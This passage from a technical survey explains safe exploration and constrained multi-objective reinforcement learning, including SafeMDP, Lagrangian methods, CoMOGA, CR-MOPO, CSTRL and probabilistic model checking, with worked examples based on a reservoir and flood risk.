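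Instead of going straight to A, the operator could open the gates slightly further each season and watch for signs of damage. This precaution works only if damage builds up gradually, which the operator cannot confirm from the records. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) make the same point in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. They call safe exploration impossible without prior knowledge, for instance when safety can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

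Several kinds of prior knowledge can help an agent explore safely. The operator may already have a safe policy, which the agent can start from and fall back on. A model of the hazards can identify dangerous actions before the agent takes them. If the environment is smooth, so that similar states and actions have similar consequences, the agent can learn about untried actions from nearby ones. The agent may also know how to return to familiar states, which helps it avoid states it can't recover from. Learning from recorded data avoids exploration altogether, but the data won't show what A does if nobody has ever tried it.

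### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms with proofs of efficiency assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Under this assumption, every mistake is reversible, but an agent that crashes a helicopter cannot undo the crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much.

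Safety can be defined as the ability to return. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if the agent can then get back to its home state with probability at least 0.98. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why a designer cannot simply list the safe states and actions and forbid everything else. The same action can belong to both a safe and an unsafe policy, depending on how often the agent takes it. In the reservoir, one season of B keeps the flood risk within 0.02, but ten seasons do not.

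Planning with an average of the possible environments fails too. Suppose a gate has a 50% chance of being permanently jammed. In the average model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the other nine will too, so the probability of success is only 0.5.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore replace the definition with a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first computes the best way home, with a penalty for uncertain transitions, and then finds the most informative exploration policy that keeps the way home sufficiently reliable. The stricter condition excludes all unsafe policies, but also some safe ones.

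A test of the algorithm used a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration soon got the rover stuck in a crater, and reduced the uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. Safe exploration at level 0.98 reduced it by 7,680 units, and at level 0.70 by 35,975. In this test, the rover therefore learned more with safe exploration than with ordinary exploration, although among the safe settings it learned more at the riskier ones.

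The 0.98 applies to each step rather than to the whole expedition, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home. Turchetta and colleagues describe the guarantee the same way. Small risks can therefore still add up as described above.

### Learning from nearby states

Turchetta and colleagues combine the ability to return with smoothness. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value r(s) that must stay at or above a threshold h. The agent measures this value in the states it visits and assumes that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. It can then classify a new state s as safe if some state s′ that it already trusts satisfies

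l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on the safety value of s′ and d is the distance between the two states.

For instance, suppose the lake must stay at least 1 metre below the top of the dam, and the operator's measurements show that it stays at least 3 metres below when the gates are 60% open. The operator believes that each percentage point of gate opening changes the water level by at most L = 0.1 metres. Closing the gates to 40% would then leave a margin of at least 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 metre, so the operator can safely try it. But this guarantee depends on L being large enough. If the true rate can reach 0.2 metres per percentage point, the water could rise 1 metre above the dam.

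SafeMDP also checks that the agent can reach the new state and return from it through safe states. The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, identifies the entire region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This region may exclude some safe states because the agent can reach them only through unsafe ones. The agent then never discovers policies on the safe Pareto front that rely on those states.

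Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move, while random exploration attempted an unsafe action. Without the check for a return route, the rover got stuck, and without the safety check, it crossed the edge of the crater.

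The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The researchers had to tune the settings that describe how smooth the terrain is to get both safety and useful exploration. They also replaced the theorem's confidence intervals with less cautious ones that aim for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. The result shows that the method can work with well-chosen smoothness settings, but choosing them for an unknown planet is harder.

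Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, do not assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. Their method starts with a rough model of the system, a policy that is safe in a small region, and a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number that is zero at the target state. If a policy lowers this number at every step throughout a suitable region, the system cannot leave the region and eventually settles at the target.

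The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it predicts it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also measures the uncertainty of each prediction. It accepts a region only if the number falls even under the worst prediction within the confidence interval. The agent then collects data where it is most uncertain inside the region, improves the model and enlarges the region. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of these experiments takes the system out of the true safe region. It also guarantees that after finitely many measurements the agent has explored at least as much as an idealised agent that knows the dynamics inside the safe set to a chosen accuracy.

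In a simulation, the agent learned to balance a pendulum, starting from a model that understated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. It enlarged its safe region over 50 measurements without letting the pendulum fall. However, the practical version gives up the guarantee of full exploration, and its fixed confidence intervals hold for each state separately, not for all states together. The method also checks the safe region on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum's two variables need 10,000 points, but six variables would need a trillion. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, so a river with random rainfall would need a different proof.

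### Safe exploration since 2025

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) have the agent plan a few steps ahead at every step instead of committing to one policy in advance. Each plan must end in a set of states where a safe action is still available. Several newer methods develop this idea. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent starting from a known safe set can explore unknown dynamics as fully as safety allows, up to a chosen tolerance.

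The agent may still reach a state where it cannot certify any action as safe. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) has the agent experiment at that moment to learn enough to certify an action before the system leaves the safe set. The proof requires the agent to take measurements fast enough, which is harder when the system changes quickly, as a falling helicopter does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead hands control to a backup policy when necessary. The designer has to supply that policy and a set of states within which it can keep the system.

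*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* aims to reduce the excessive caution of earlier methods. The agent samples many possible versions of the dynamics and chooses a policy that meets a tightened cost limit in all of them. The designer must supply an initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, in every environment the model allows.

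For the proof to work, at least one of the sampled versions must be close to the real dynamics. The number of samples that guarantees this with confidence 1 − δ is

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

where d is the number of state variables and φ measures how hard it is for a random sample to be close enough. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, two state variables require about 66,000 samples, and four require about 1.5 billion. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice. But the formal guarantee does not cover a run that uses fewer.

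These methods differ in how useful they are for learning a whole front. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* pursues a single reward and explores further only when the best-looking policy would not provide enough information. This saves effort, but the agent may not learn about states that matter for another trade-off. Li and colleagues note that a new preference may then require new interaction with the environment. SafeMDP, by contrast, maps the safe region without pursuing any reward, so an operator could use the same map for all ten preferences and take the risk of exploring only once.

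## Can an agent learn trade-offs without breaking a safety limit?

An agent can learn to respect a safety limit by breaking it and then correcting itself, or it can start from a policy already known to be safe and move away from it only as far as its data justify. Most multi-objective methods with safety constraints take the first approach. That is acceptable in a simulator, where floods harm nobody, as long as the final policy is safe, but an agent that learns on the real river needs the second approach.

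### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods are the algorithms, described earlier, that adjust the weight on the cost during training. The weight, now written λ and called the Lagrange multiplier, follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − τ))

where C(π) is the expected cost of the current policy, τ is the limit and η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

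These methods are easy to add to existing algorithms, many of which train a policy using each action's advantage. The advantage is how much better an action does than the policy's average in that state. A Lagrangian version replaces the reward advantage A_R with A_R − λA_C, where A_C is the same quantity for costs. If the reservoir agent currently runs B, switching to A adds 4 units of power and 0.08 to the flood probability. At λ = 40 the combined advantage of A is 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, so training makes A more likely. At λ = 60 it is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so training makes A less likely.

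The penalty multiplier λ has to rise before it deters the agent, and in the meantime the agent breaks the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The usual update is a form of integral control, in which λ depends on the sum of past errors. Stooke et al. add a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing.

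Suppose each season of A adds 5 to λ, so λ takes ten seasons to reach 50. A proportional term that adds another 25 while A is running would cut this to five seasons, but the agent would still break the limit by running A for those five. The method of Stooke and colleagues achieved the best results of its time on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

### Turning objectives into constraints

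A neural network policy has many adjustable parameters. Each objective's gradient is the direction of change in those parameters that improves the objective fastest. These gradients can conflict, so that a step that improves the weighted sum makes one objective worse. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which one gradient is much larger than the other and training on the weighted sum gets stuck at a poor solution.

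They also avoid Lagrange multipliers, because an error in the multiplier can cause an error in the policy and vice versa. Their algorithm, CoMOGA, instead treats the objectives as additional constraints on each update. It looks for the smallest change Δ in the parameters that solves

minimise ΔᵀHΔ subject to gᵢ·Δ ≥ ωᵢeᵢ for every objective i, and Cₖ + bₖ·Δ ≤ τₖ for every safety constraint k

Here H is a matrix that defines the size of a change, and gᵢ and bₖ are the gradients of the objectives and costs. The number eᵢ is the most that objective i could improve in one step of the permitted size, and ωᵢ is the preference for that objective. The algorithm then shortens Δ if it exceeds the permitted size. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm ignores the objectives for that update and only repairs the violation.

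Suppose a reservoir policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 1 to power but takes 0.6 from irrigation, while raising the second by one unit adds 0.8 to irrigation and leaves power unchanged. The preference weights are 1 for power and 0.5 for irrigation, and each step can have a length of 1. A step that follows the gradient of the weighted sum raises power by about 0.87 but lowers irrigation by 0.12. A CoMOGA step raises power by 0.59 and irrigation by 0.29, which matches the two-to-one ratio of the preference weights.

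CoMOGA covers many trade-offs with one network that takes the preference as an input. It computes a separate update for each of several sampled preferences, then trains the network to imitate all the updated policies. After training, users can pick a policy by entering a preference.

Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the algorithm converges to a policy on the safe Pareto front. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and the existence of a policy that stays strictly within every limit. It does not bound the number or size of violations before convergence. Each update relies on a linear approximation, so an update that looks safe can break a limit, which is why the algorithm needs its repair step.

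The experiments used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. In one set, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots had to follow speed commands and save energy while meeting three constraints on balance, height and foot timing. CoMOGA met all the constraints and achieved the highest hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible trade-offs the learned policies cover. It also met the constraints in four navigation tasks with obstacles, while two Lagrangian competitors, LP3 and an adapted version of PD-MORL, each broke a limit in at least one. Combining Lagrange multipliers with an existing method for avoiding gradient conflicts also worked less well than CoMOGA, and the four-legged robot broke one of its limits.

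Because CoMOGA does not let any objective get worse, the policies it learns may cover only a narrow part of the front, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If flood risk is one of the objectives, a reservoir agent that starts from E can improve to B, but it cannot reach A, which floods more often than E, or C, which produces less power than E. A follow-up for acrobatic robots, *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024), simplifies the algorithm and learns a policy for a single trade-off.

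### Alternating between progress and repair

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule in an algorithm called CR-MOPO. At each update, the agent estimates its current policy's cost for each constraint. If every estimate is within its limit plus a small tolerance β, the agent adds the policy to a list of acceptable ones, then updates it to improve the objectives. Otherwise, the agent picks one violated constraint and updates the policy to reduce the cost for that constraint. At the end, the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from the list.

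In the improvement step, the agent looks for the direction that maximizes the smallest weighted improvement among the objectives. Two penalties keep it from changing the policy too much or straying too far from the weighted average of the gradients. Because the agent estimates the gradients from a limited number of runs, the same random errors affect both the gradients and the weights that combine them, which biases the step. Averaging the weights over successive updates can reduce this bias.

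The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that the returned policy exceeds each limit by at most β on average, where β is proportional to 1/√T after T updates. If β were 0.02 after 10,000 updates, a policy trained under a flood limit of 0.05 could have a flood probability of 0.07. Halving β would take 40,000 updates in total. The theorem does not cover the policies that the agent ran before repairing them, because those never enter the list.

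Its performance guarantee is also limited, because it measures the gap to the best safe policy using whichever weights on the objectives make that gap smallest. A small gap therefore shows that the policy is close to some point on the safe front, but not necessarily the one the operator wanted.

Gu and colleagues tested CR-MOPO on simulated robots. In a walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, it scored over 600 for movement and 800 for height, while LP3 scored about 250 and 800. In a humanoid task, it scored about 600 for moving left and at least 400 for moving forward, while LP3 scored about 400 and 300. In most tasks, however, violations began to fall only after 40 epochs (rounds of training), so these experiments provide no evidence that CR-MOPO is safe from the start of training.

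A variant of CR-MOPO keeps the safety constraint but also treats the cost as an objective. In a simulated running task with a strict limit, this variant met the limit more reliably and performed better than the original. Making safety an objective as well can help an agent stay away from its limit, which Gu and colleagues compare to running in the middle of a road instead of along the edge, where every misstep requires a correction.

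### Starting from a policy known to be safe

To avoid violations during training, Li and colleagues assume that the agent already has a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost γ is below the limit τ. Their example is a rule-based driving controller that keeps to low speeds and prioritizes avoiding collisions. In the basic version of their algorithm, CSTRL, the agent must also know γ. It has to learn the rewards, the other costs and the transition probabilities without ever exceeding the limit.

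*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) makes the same assumption for an earlier, single-objective algorithm. Its proof also works if the agent knows only an upper bound on γ, which an operator is more likely to have than the exact value.

After each episode, CSTRL updates its averages for the rewards, costs and transitions of every action in every state. Each average has a margin of error that shrinks as the agent collects more data. The algorithm uses these margins in opposite ways for rewards and for safety.

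1. It adds the margin of error to each estimated reward, so that actions it has rarely tried look attractive.
2. It shifts its policy towards actions with high optimistic rewards. If necessary, it then adjusts the result to the nearest policy that could still be within the limit, given the margins of error. This prevents a few unlucky runs from ruling out the best safe policy.
3. It computes the highest expected cost, U, that this candidate policy could plausibly have. For this it adds the margins of error to the costs and assumes the worst transition probabilities that are consistent with the data.
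4. At the start of the next episode, it tosses a biased coin to decide whether to run the candidate or the known safe policy, and keeps to that choice until the episode ends.

If U is above the limit, the probability of running the candidate is

p = (τ − γ) / (U − γ)

The expected cost is then at most pU + (1 − p)γ, which equals τ. If U is within the limit, the agent always runs the candidate. With several constraints, it computes p for each one and uses the smallest.

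Suppose the reservoir's flood limit is 0.05, the known safe policy is B, with γ = 0.02, and the candidate policy is A. As the agent learns more about A, it can run A more often.

| Upper bound on A's flood probability | Share of seasons with A | Expected power | True overall flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 3.1% | 6.12 | 0.022 |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 6.67 | 0.033 |
| 0.12 | 30% | 7.2 | 0.044 |
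| 0.10 (exact) | 37.5% | 7.5 | 0.05 |

Expected power rises to 7.5, the most any policy can produce under this limit, and the overall flood probability never exceeds 0.05. The table simplifies the process by keeping A as the candidate throughout. Once the data showed that A alone exceeds the limit, CSTRL would propose a mixture of settings instead and would need the fallback less often.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, neither the final policy nor any training episode violates the limit. But the guarantee applies to the coin toss and the candidate together. As with the earlier mixture of A and B, the limit is therefore guaranteed only before the toss and may not hold once the outcome is known.

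Learning A's cost precisely also takes a long time. For a plan of one million seasons with δ = 0.05, the formula for the margin of error in costs gives about √(19.8/2n) after n seasons of A. If the average so far matches A's true flood probability, getting the upper bound down to 0.20 takes about 1,000 seasons of A. Getting it down to 0.12 takes about 25,000 seasons, in which the valley would flood about 2,500 times without any of these floods counting as a violation.

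Li and colleagues also cover stepwise limits, which cap the expected cost at a particular step instead of the total over an episode. If a season has ten weekly decisions, a total limit of 0.05 lets the agent take all of the risk in one week, while a limit of 0.005 on each week prevents this. Both types cap an average over possible runs.

### Choosing a point on the safe front

CSTRL learns a policy for one preference at a time. As the reservoir example showed, a weighted sum cannot single out a mixture such as 37.5% A and 62.5% B. Li and colleagues therefore minimise

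μ log Σᵢ exp( λᵢ (Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ) / μ )

where Vᵢ is the policy's value on objective i and Vᵢ* is the best value that any safe policy achieves on it. The λᵢ are now preference weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and ι is a small constant that keeps every shortfall positive. As the smoothing parameter μ approaches zero, the formula approaches the largest of the weighted shortfalls. This limit is the classical Tchebycheff scalarization, which judges a policy by the objective on which it does worst.

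The largest shortfall can switch abruptly from one objective to another, which causes trouble for gradient-based algorithms. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) introduced a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization to solve this problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applied it to multi-objective reinforcement learning, but without safety constraints.

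Suppose the flood limit is 0.02 and the council still wants to trade power against flood risk below it. The safe front is then the line from B to C. If both objectives run from 0 at the worse end to 1 at the better end, a policy that runs B with probability q and C otherwise falls short by 1 − q on power and by q on flood risk. With weights of 0.7 on power and 0.3 on flood risk, a weighted sum selects B alone, as it does for any weight on power above 0.5. The Tchebycheff formula minimizes the larger of 0.7(1 − q) and 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7. The smooth version with μ = 0.1 and a negligible ι gives q of about 0.78.

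Li and colleagues prove that, for any set of positive weights, any two policies that minimise their formula have the same value on each objective. Different trade-offs therefore cannot tie for the minimum, unlike at w = 50, where such ties made the weighted sum useless.

To estimate the best safe values Vᵢ*, CSTRL runs an extra learner for each objective, with its own coin toss and its own data. With two objectives, each "episode" in the theorem is therefore three runs on the river.

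After training, CSTRL produces a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran. Costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the average is safe if every policy was safe. In contrast, the algorithm in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* returns one of its training policies at random.

CSTRL, as written, is difficult to use in practice because it averages the occupancy measures under the true transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. An operator could instead get the same expected rewards and costs by picking one of the training policies at random for each run and following it, including its coin toss.

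### How long does safe learning take?

Performance improves much more slowly than the simple 1/√T rate suggests. The largest term in the bound on the gap to the best safe policy is, apart from constants and logarithms,

φ H³ |S|^(3/2) √(|A|/T), with φ = d²/(τ − γ)²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the number of steps that the limit covers.

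In a problem with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the gap can never exceed 10. If the limit on total cost is 1 unit above the cost of the known safe policy, the bound drops below 10 only after about 500 trillion episodes. The algorithm may learn far faster in practice, but Li and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how fast it learns.

The factor φ depends heavily on the starting policy. With a reservoir limit of 0.05, B leaves a margin of 0.03, so φ is about 1,100. C never floods and leaves a margin of 0.05, so φ is 400. Because the number of episodes in this term grows with the square of φ, starting from C requires about an eighth as many. But C produces little power in the meantime. At an upper bound of 0.20, an agent that falls back on C can run A in 25% of seasons, compared with 16.7% for one that falls back on B, but it averages only 4 units of power,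 compared with 6.67 with B.

A very cautious starting policy therefore helps the agent learn, although a productive one is useful while the agent is still learning. If the starting policy is exactly at the limit, γ equals τ and p is zero for any candidate that might exceed the limit, so the agent can only try candidates it has already shown to be safe.

### Exploring once for every preference

If the council changes its preference, CSTRL has to start learning again. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores before anyone has stated a preference. The agent is rewarded for visiting states and trying actions whose rewards or transitions it is still uncertain about, rather than for power or irrigation. The same coin toss keeps every episode of this exploration within the limit.

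When someone later states a preference, the algorithm computes a policy from the recorded data without returning to the river. The bound on the gap has two parts. One shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of exploration episodes, and the other as 1/√K, where K is the number of planning iterations. More planning takes only computer time, but it doesn't reduce the part that depends on exploration.

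The safety proof for PF-CSTRL relies on confidence bounds that do not depend on the preference. If these bounds hold, the policy for every preference is safe. The operator can therefore offer the council any number of policies at the same overall confidence level of 1 − δ, whereas certifying each policy separately would lower the overall confidence.

PF-CSTRL's main exploration term is larger than CSTRL's by a factor of H√|S|, which is 100 in the problem with 100 states and 10 steps. Guaranteeing the same gap would therefore take about 10,000 times as many episodes. Both bounds may be loose, so this comparison does not show which algorithm learns faster in practice. PF-CSTRL also requires everything the council might care about to be specified in advance. If the agent recorded power and irrigation but not the number of fish, no choice of weights can produce a policy that protects the fish.

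### When the agent knows less

Operators may trust an existing policy without knowing its exact cost. In this case, Li and colleagues have the agent run the policy repeatedly until its average cost is clearly below the limit. The agent then continues as before, using a cautious upper estimate of the cost in place of γ. The agent still never violates the limit, because the policy it runs during this first phase is safe.

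For B, with a margin of 0.03, a plan of one million seasons and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows the first phase to last up to about 160,000 seasons. The cautious estimate may also use up as much as half of the margin. If the agent estimates B's flood probability at 0.035, it can run A in at most 23% of seasons, even after learning A's flood probability exactly. If it also knew B's exactly, it could run A in up to 37.5% of seasons.

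If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to search for one. In this version of the algorithm, one component looks for policies with a low weighted sum of costs, while another shifts the weights towards constraints the agent has been failing to meet. The search stops when the accumulated costs are far enough below the limits to rule out luck. The agent's safe policy is then to choose at random among the policies it tried, and it stays within the limits from then on.

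Li and colleagues describe the total violation in this version as constant because the bound does not grow with the length of training, but it can still be very large. In the problem with 100 states, if the best policy for safety has a margin of 1, the search may take around 500 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no limit applies during any of them. A bound on total violation does not help if running A once destroys the dam, so safe exploration needs prior knowledge.

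### From tables to neural networks

The proofs for CoMOGA, CR-MOPO and CSTRL all assume finitely many states and actions. A lake's level is continuous, so an operator would have to divide it into intervals, and do the same for snowpack, rainfall and anything else that affects floods. Going from 100 states to 10,000 multiplies the number of episodes in CSTRL's main term by a million. With 10,000 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, CSTRL would also have to solve an optimisation problem with about 5 billion variables at each update.

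Neural networks avoid this growth by treating similar states alike, but CSTRL's confidence bounds depend on counting visits to each state. With a camera image or a precise water level as input, the agent may never see the same state twice, so every count stays at zero or one and the margins of error never shrink. CoMOGA and CR-MOPO work with neural networks, but their results in that setting are measurements from simulated robots, which do not prove that the next training run will be safe.

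CSTRL also assumes that the river does not change, and it never rechecks a cost that it takes as known. If a wetter climate raised B's flood probability to 0.04 and left A's unchanged, running A in 37.5% of seasons would produce an overall flood probability of 0.0625.

The coin toss is easier to apply to neural networks than the rest of CSTRL because it does not require finitely many states. An operator could run a neural network in a fraction (τ − γ)/(U − γ) of episodes and a trusted rule-based controller in the rest. The expected cost would stay within the limit τ as long as γ and U are valid upper bounds on the costs of the controller and the network, respectively. The only certain upper bound on an untested network's flood probability is 1, so the operator could use the network in about 3% of seasons.

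## How can the achievable trade-offs be computed with proof?

CSTRL takes so many episodes because it has to learn the river's probabilities while it runs the dam. An operator who already has a model with known probabilities can calculate the trade-offs without running the dam. The standard tool is model checking, which automatically computes whether a model satisfies a stated property, or with what probability. Multi-objective model checking determines whether a single policy can satisfy several properties at once, each with its own required probability.

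### Turning requirements into a linear program

Engineers often write the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. LTL can express "the valley never floods", "the lake eventually refills" and "the turbines run infinitely often". All LTL properties are ω-regular, which means that an automaton, a machine with finite memory, can check them on an infinite run.

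Etessami and colleagues attach such automata to the model, so that each state records the condition of the river and the run's progress on each requirement. In a finite model, a run almost surely ends up in a group of states that it keeps revisiting, and this group determines which requirements the run satisfies. For each combination of requirements, the algorithm finds the states from which some policy satisfies them all with probability 1. This reduces the problem of satisfying requirements over an infinite run to the problem of reaching those states.

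The probability of reaching a state can be calculated with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum. The unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, written y(s, a) for action a in state s. Every state s that is not a target must satisfy

Σₐ y(s, a) − Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) = α(s)

where P is the transition probability and α(s) is the probability of starting in s. In other words, the expected number of departures from a state equals the expected number of arrivals plus the probability of starting there.

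Suppose the operator plans for two seasons and stops at the first flood. Running A in the first season leaves a 0.9 probability of reaching the second, so the entries for the second season must add up to 0.9. If they are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the policy runs A in the second season with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third. The total flood probability is then 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.142. A limit on this probability is a linear inequality in y, so a standard solver can decide whether any policy meets all the requirements together.

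Etessami and colleagues prove that this method finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. If any policy can reach the targets with the required probabilities, even one that uses its whole history, then so can a policy that depends only on the current state of the enlarged model. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the model but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formulas, so a complicated requirement can add far more computing time than a larger river.

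The exact Pareto front may have too many corners to list, but an algorithm can compute an approximate front in time polynomial in the model's size and in 1/ε. For every achievable vector r, the approximate front contains an achievable vector t with r ≤ (1 + ε)t.

This definition requires a small ε when the bad event is rare. If the best policy keeps the valley dry with probability 0.98 and ε is 0.05, the best policy on the approximate front may achieve only 0.98/1.05, or about 0.933. The flood probability would then be 0.067 instead of 0.02. Keeping it below 0.021 requires an ε of about 0.001. A coarse front may therefore leave out a safe policy, but the policies it lists do achieve their listed values, so it doesn't overstate their safety.

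If every requirement is that a property holds with probability 1, or with probability above 0, the algorithm needs only the set of possible transitions, not their exact probabilities. In the reservoir example, C is the only setting that avoids flooding with probability 1, and this remains true if B's flood probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04.

Multi-objective queries can also help engineers verify a large system in parts. Suppose an upstream dam keeps its releases moderate with probability at least 0.98. The engineers then check whether any pattern of releases that meets this condition could lower the downstream town's probability of staying dry below 0.95. If none can, they have verified the 0.95 guarantee without building a joint model of both dams.

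### Answering a query step by step

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaces the large linear program with a series of ordinary single-objective problems. To check whether some policy achieves a requested point, such as 7 units of power at a flood probability of 0.05, the algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Choose weights for which the requested point scores higher than every policy found so far.
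2. Find a policy that maximises the weighted sum, and compute its value on each objective.
3. If this policy scores below the requested point, stop. The request is impossible.
4. Otherwise, add the policy to the list. If a mixture of the listed policies is at least as good as the request on every objective, stop, because the request is achievable. If not, return to step 1.

The table shows how the algorithm handles two requests, one for 7 units of power and one for 8. Both require a flood probability of at most 0.05. The weights are those the paper's selection rule would give.

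| Quantity to maximise | Best setting | Its score | Score of the request for 7 | Score of the request for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alone | A | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Minus flood probability | C | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Power − 80 × flood probability | B | 4.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Power − 50 × flood probability | A or B | 5 | – | 5.5 |

After the first two rounds, the list contains A and C. Any mixture of the two that meets the flood limit produces at most 6 units, so neither request is settled. The third round adds B, which settles the request for 7 units, because running A in 25% to 37.5% of seasons and B in the rest produces at least 7 units and keeps the flood probability at or below 0.05.

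Checking the request for 8 units takes another round. At a weight of 50, any policy that met the request would score at least 8 − 50 × 0.05 = 5.5. The best possible score at that weight is 5, so no policy can meet the request.

The weight of 50 is a certificate of impossibility. Someone who distrusts the software can confirm the result by scoring the five settings by hand. In a model with many seasons, the certificate also needs an upper bound for each state on the score that can still be obtained from there. A checker then confirms that no action in any state leads to a score above that state's bound. This check is much simpler than finding the best policy, so the checking program can be short enough for a person to inspect.

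A similar procedure finds the most power under the limit, the 7.5 units calculated earlier. To draw the whole front, the algorithm uses the policies it has found as a lower bound and the certificates as an upper bound, and it stops when the gap between them is small enough.

Forejt and colleagues solve the single-objective problems by value iteration, which starts from a rough estimate of each state's value and improves it round by round. On a model with 61,017 states, the older linear program took 144 seconds and their method took less than one. The largest model, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took 66 minutes for one query and 89 minutes for the whole front. Adding a third objective can make the computation much longer. In a team-formation model with 908,000 states, computing the front took 6 points and 13 seconds with two objectives, and 57 points and 142 seconds with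 three.

The number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case, although it stayed small in these tests. Numerical error is harder to notice. The proof of the main algorithm assumes each single-objective problem is solved exactly, but the published version of value iteration stops once no estimate rises by more than a set threshold, which was one in a million in the experiments. Suppose a cracked dam has a one in ten million chance of failing each day and nobody repairs it. The dam is certain to fail eventually, but the first iteration that accounts for the crack raises the estimate by only one in ten million, so the computation stops and returns a failure probability of 0.0000001 instead of 1.

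Checking the answer state by state would expose this mistake, because one more round would raise the estimate above its supposed upper bound. The mistake also cannot happen if the property has a deadline, such as "no failure within 100 days", because the computation then runs for exactly that many rounds.

### Searching for fixed policies

Forejt and colleagues' algorithm can recommend a coin toss, but never a fixed setting such as D, because no weighted sum selects D. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which can find policies like D. IPRO can also work without a known model if a reinforcement learning algorithm does the searching.

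IPRO splits the search for the front into constrained problems that each maximise a single number. In each problem, a solver looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that beats a given point on every objective. If only fixed settings are allowed in the reservoir, IPRO would proceed as follows.

1. It finds the best setting for each objective separately, which gives A for power and C for flood risk.
2. Any other setting on the front must produce more than 2 units and have a flood probability below 0.10. The solver looks for one and returns B.
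3. No remaining setting on the front can be better than B on both objectives or worse on both. One possibility is a setting with more than 6 units and a flood probability below 0.10. The solver finds none, so IPRO rules out that region.
4. The other possibility is a setting with more than 2 units and a flood probability below 0.02. The solver returns D.
5. Two more searches, one on each side of D, find nothing. IPRO stops with A, B, C and D.

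At each stage, the unexplored regions limit how far a missing policy can be from the nearest one already found. If both objectives are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this distance is at most 0.5 after step 2 and at most 0.2 after step 3. The missing policy, D, is about 0.19 from C. An operator who stops early therefore knows how much better the remaining choices could be.

Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO finds, in finitely many searches, a set of policies that comes within any chosen positive tolerance of every point on the front. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the rescaled objectives, the upper bound is 199 searches for two objectives, 29,701 for three and about 3.9 million for four. Each search may require training a new policy, so the bound quickly becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

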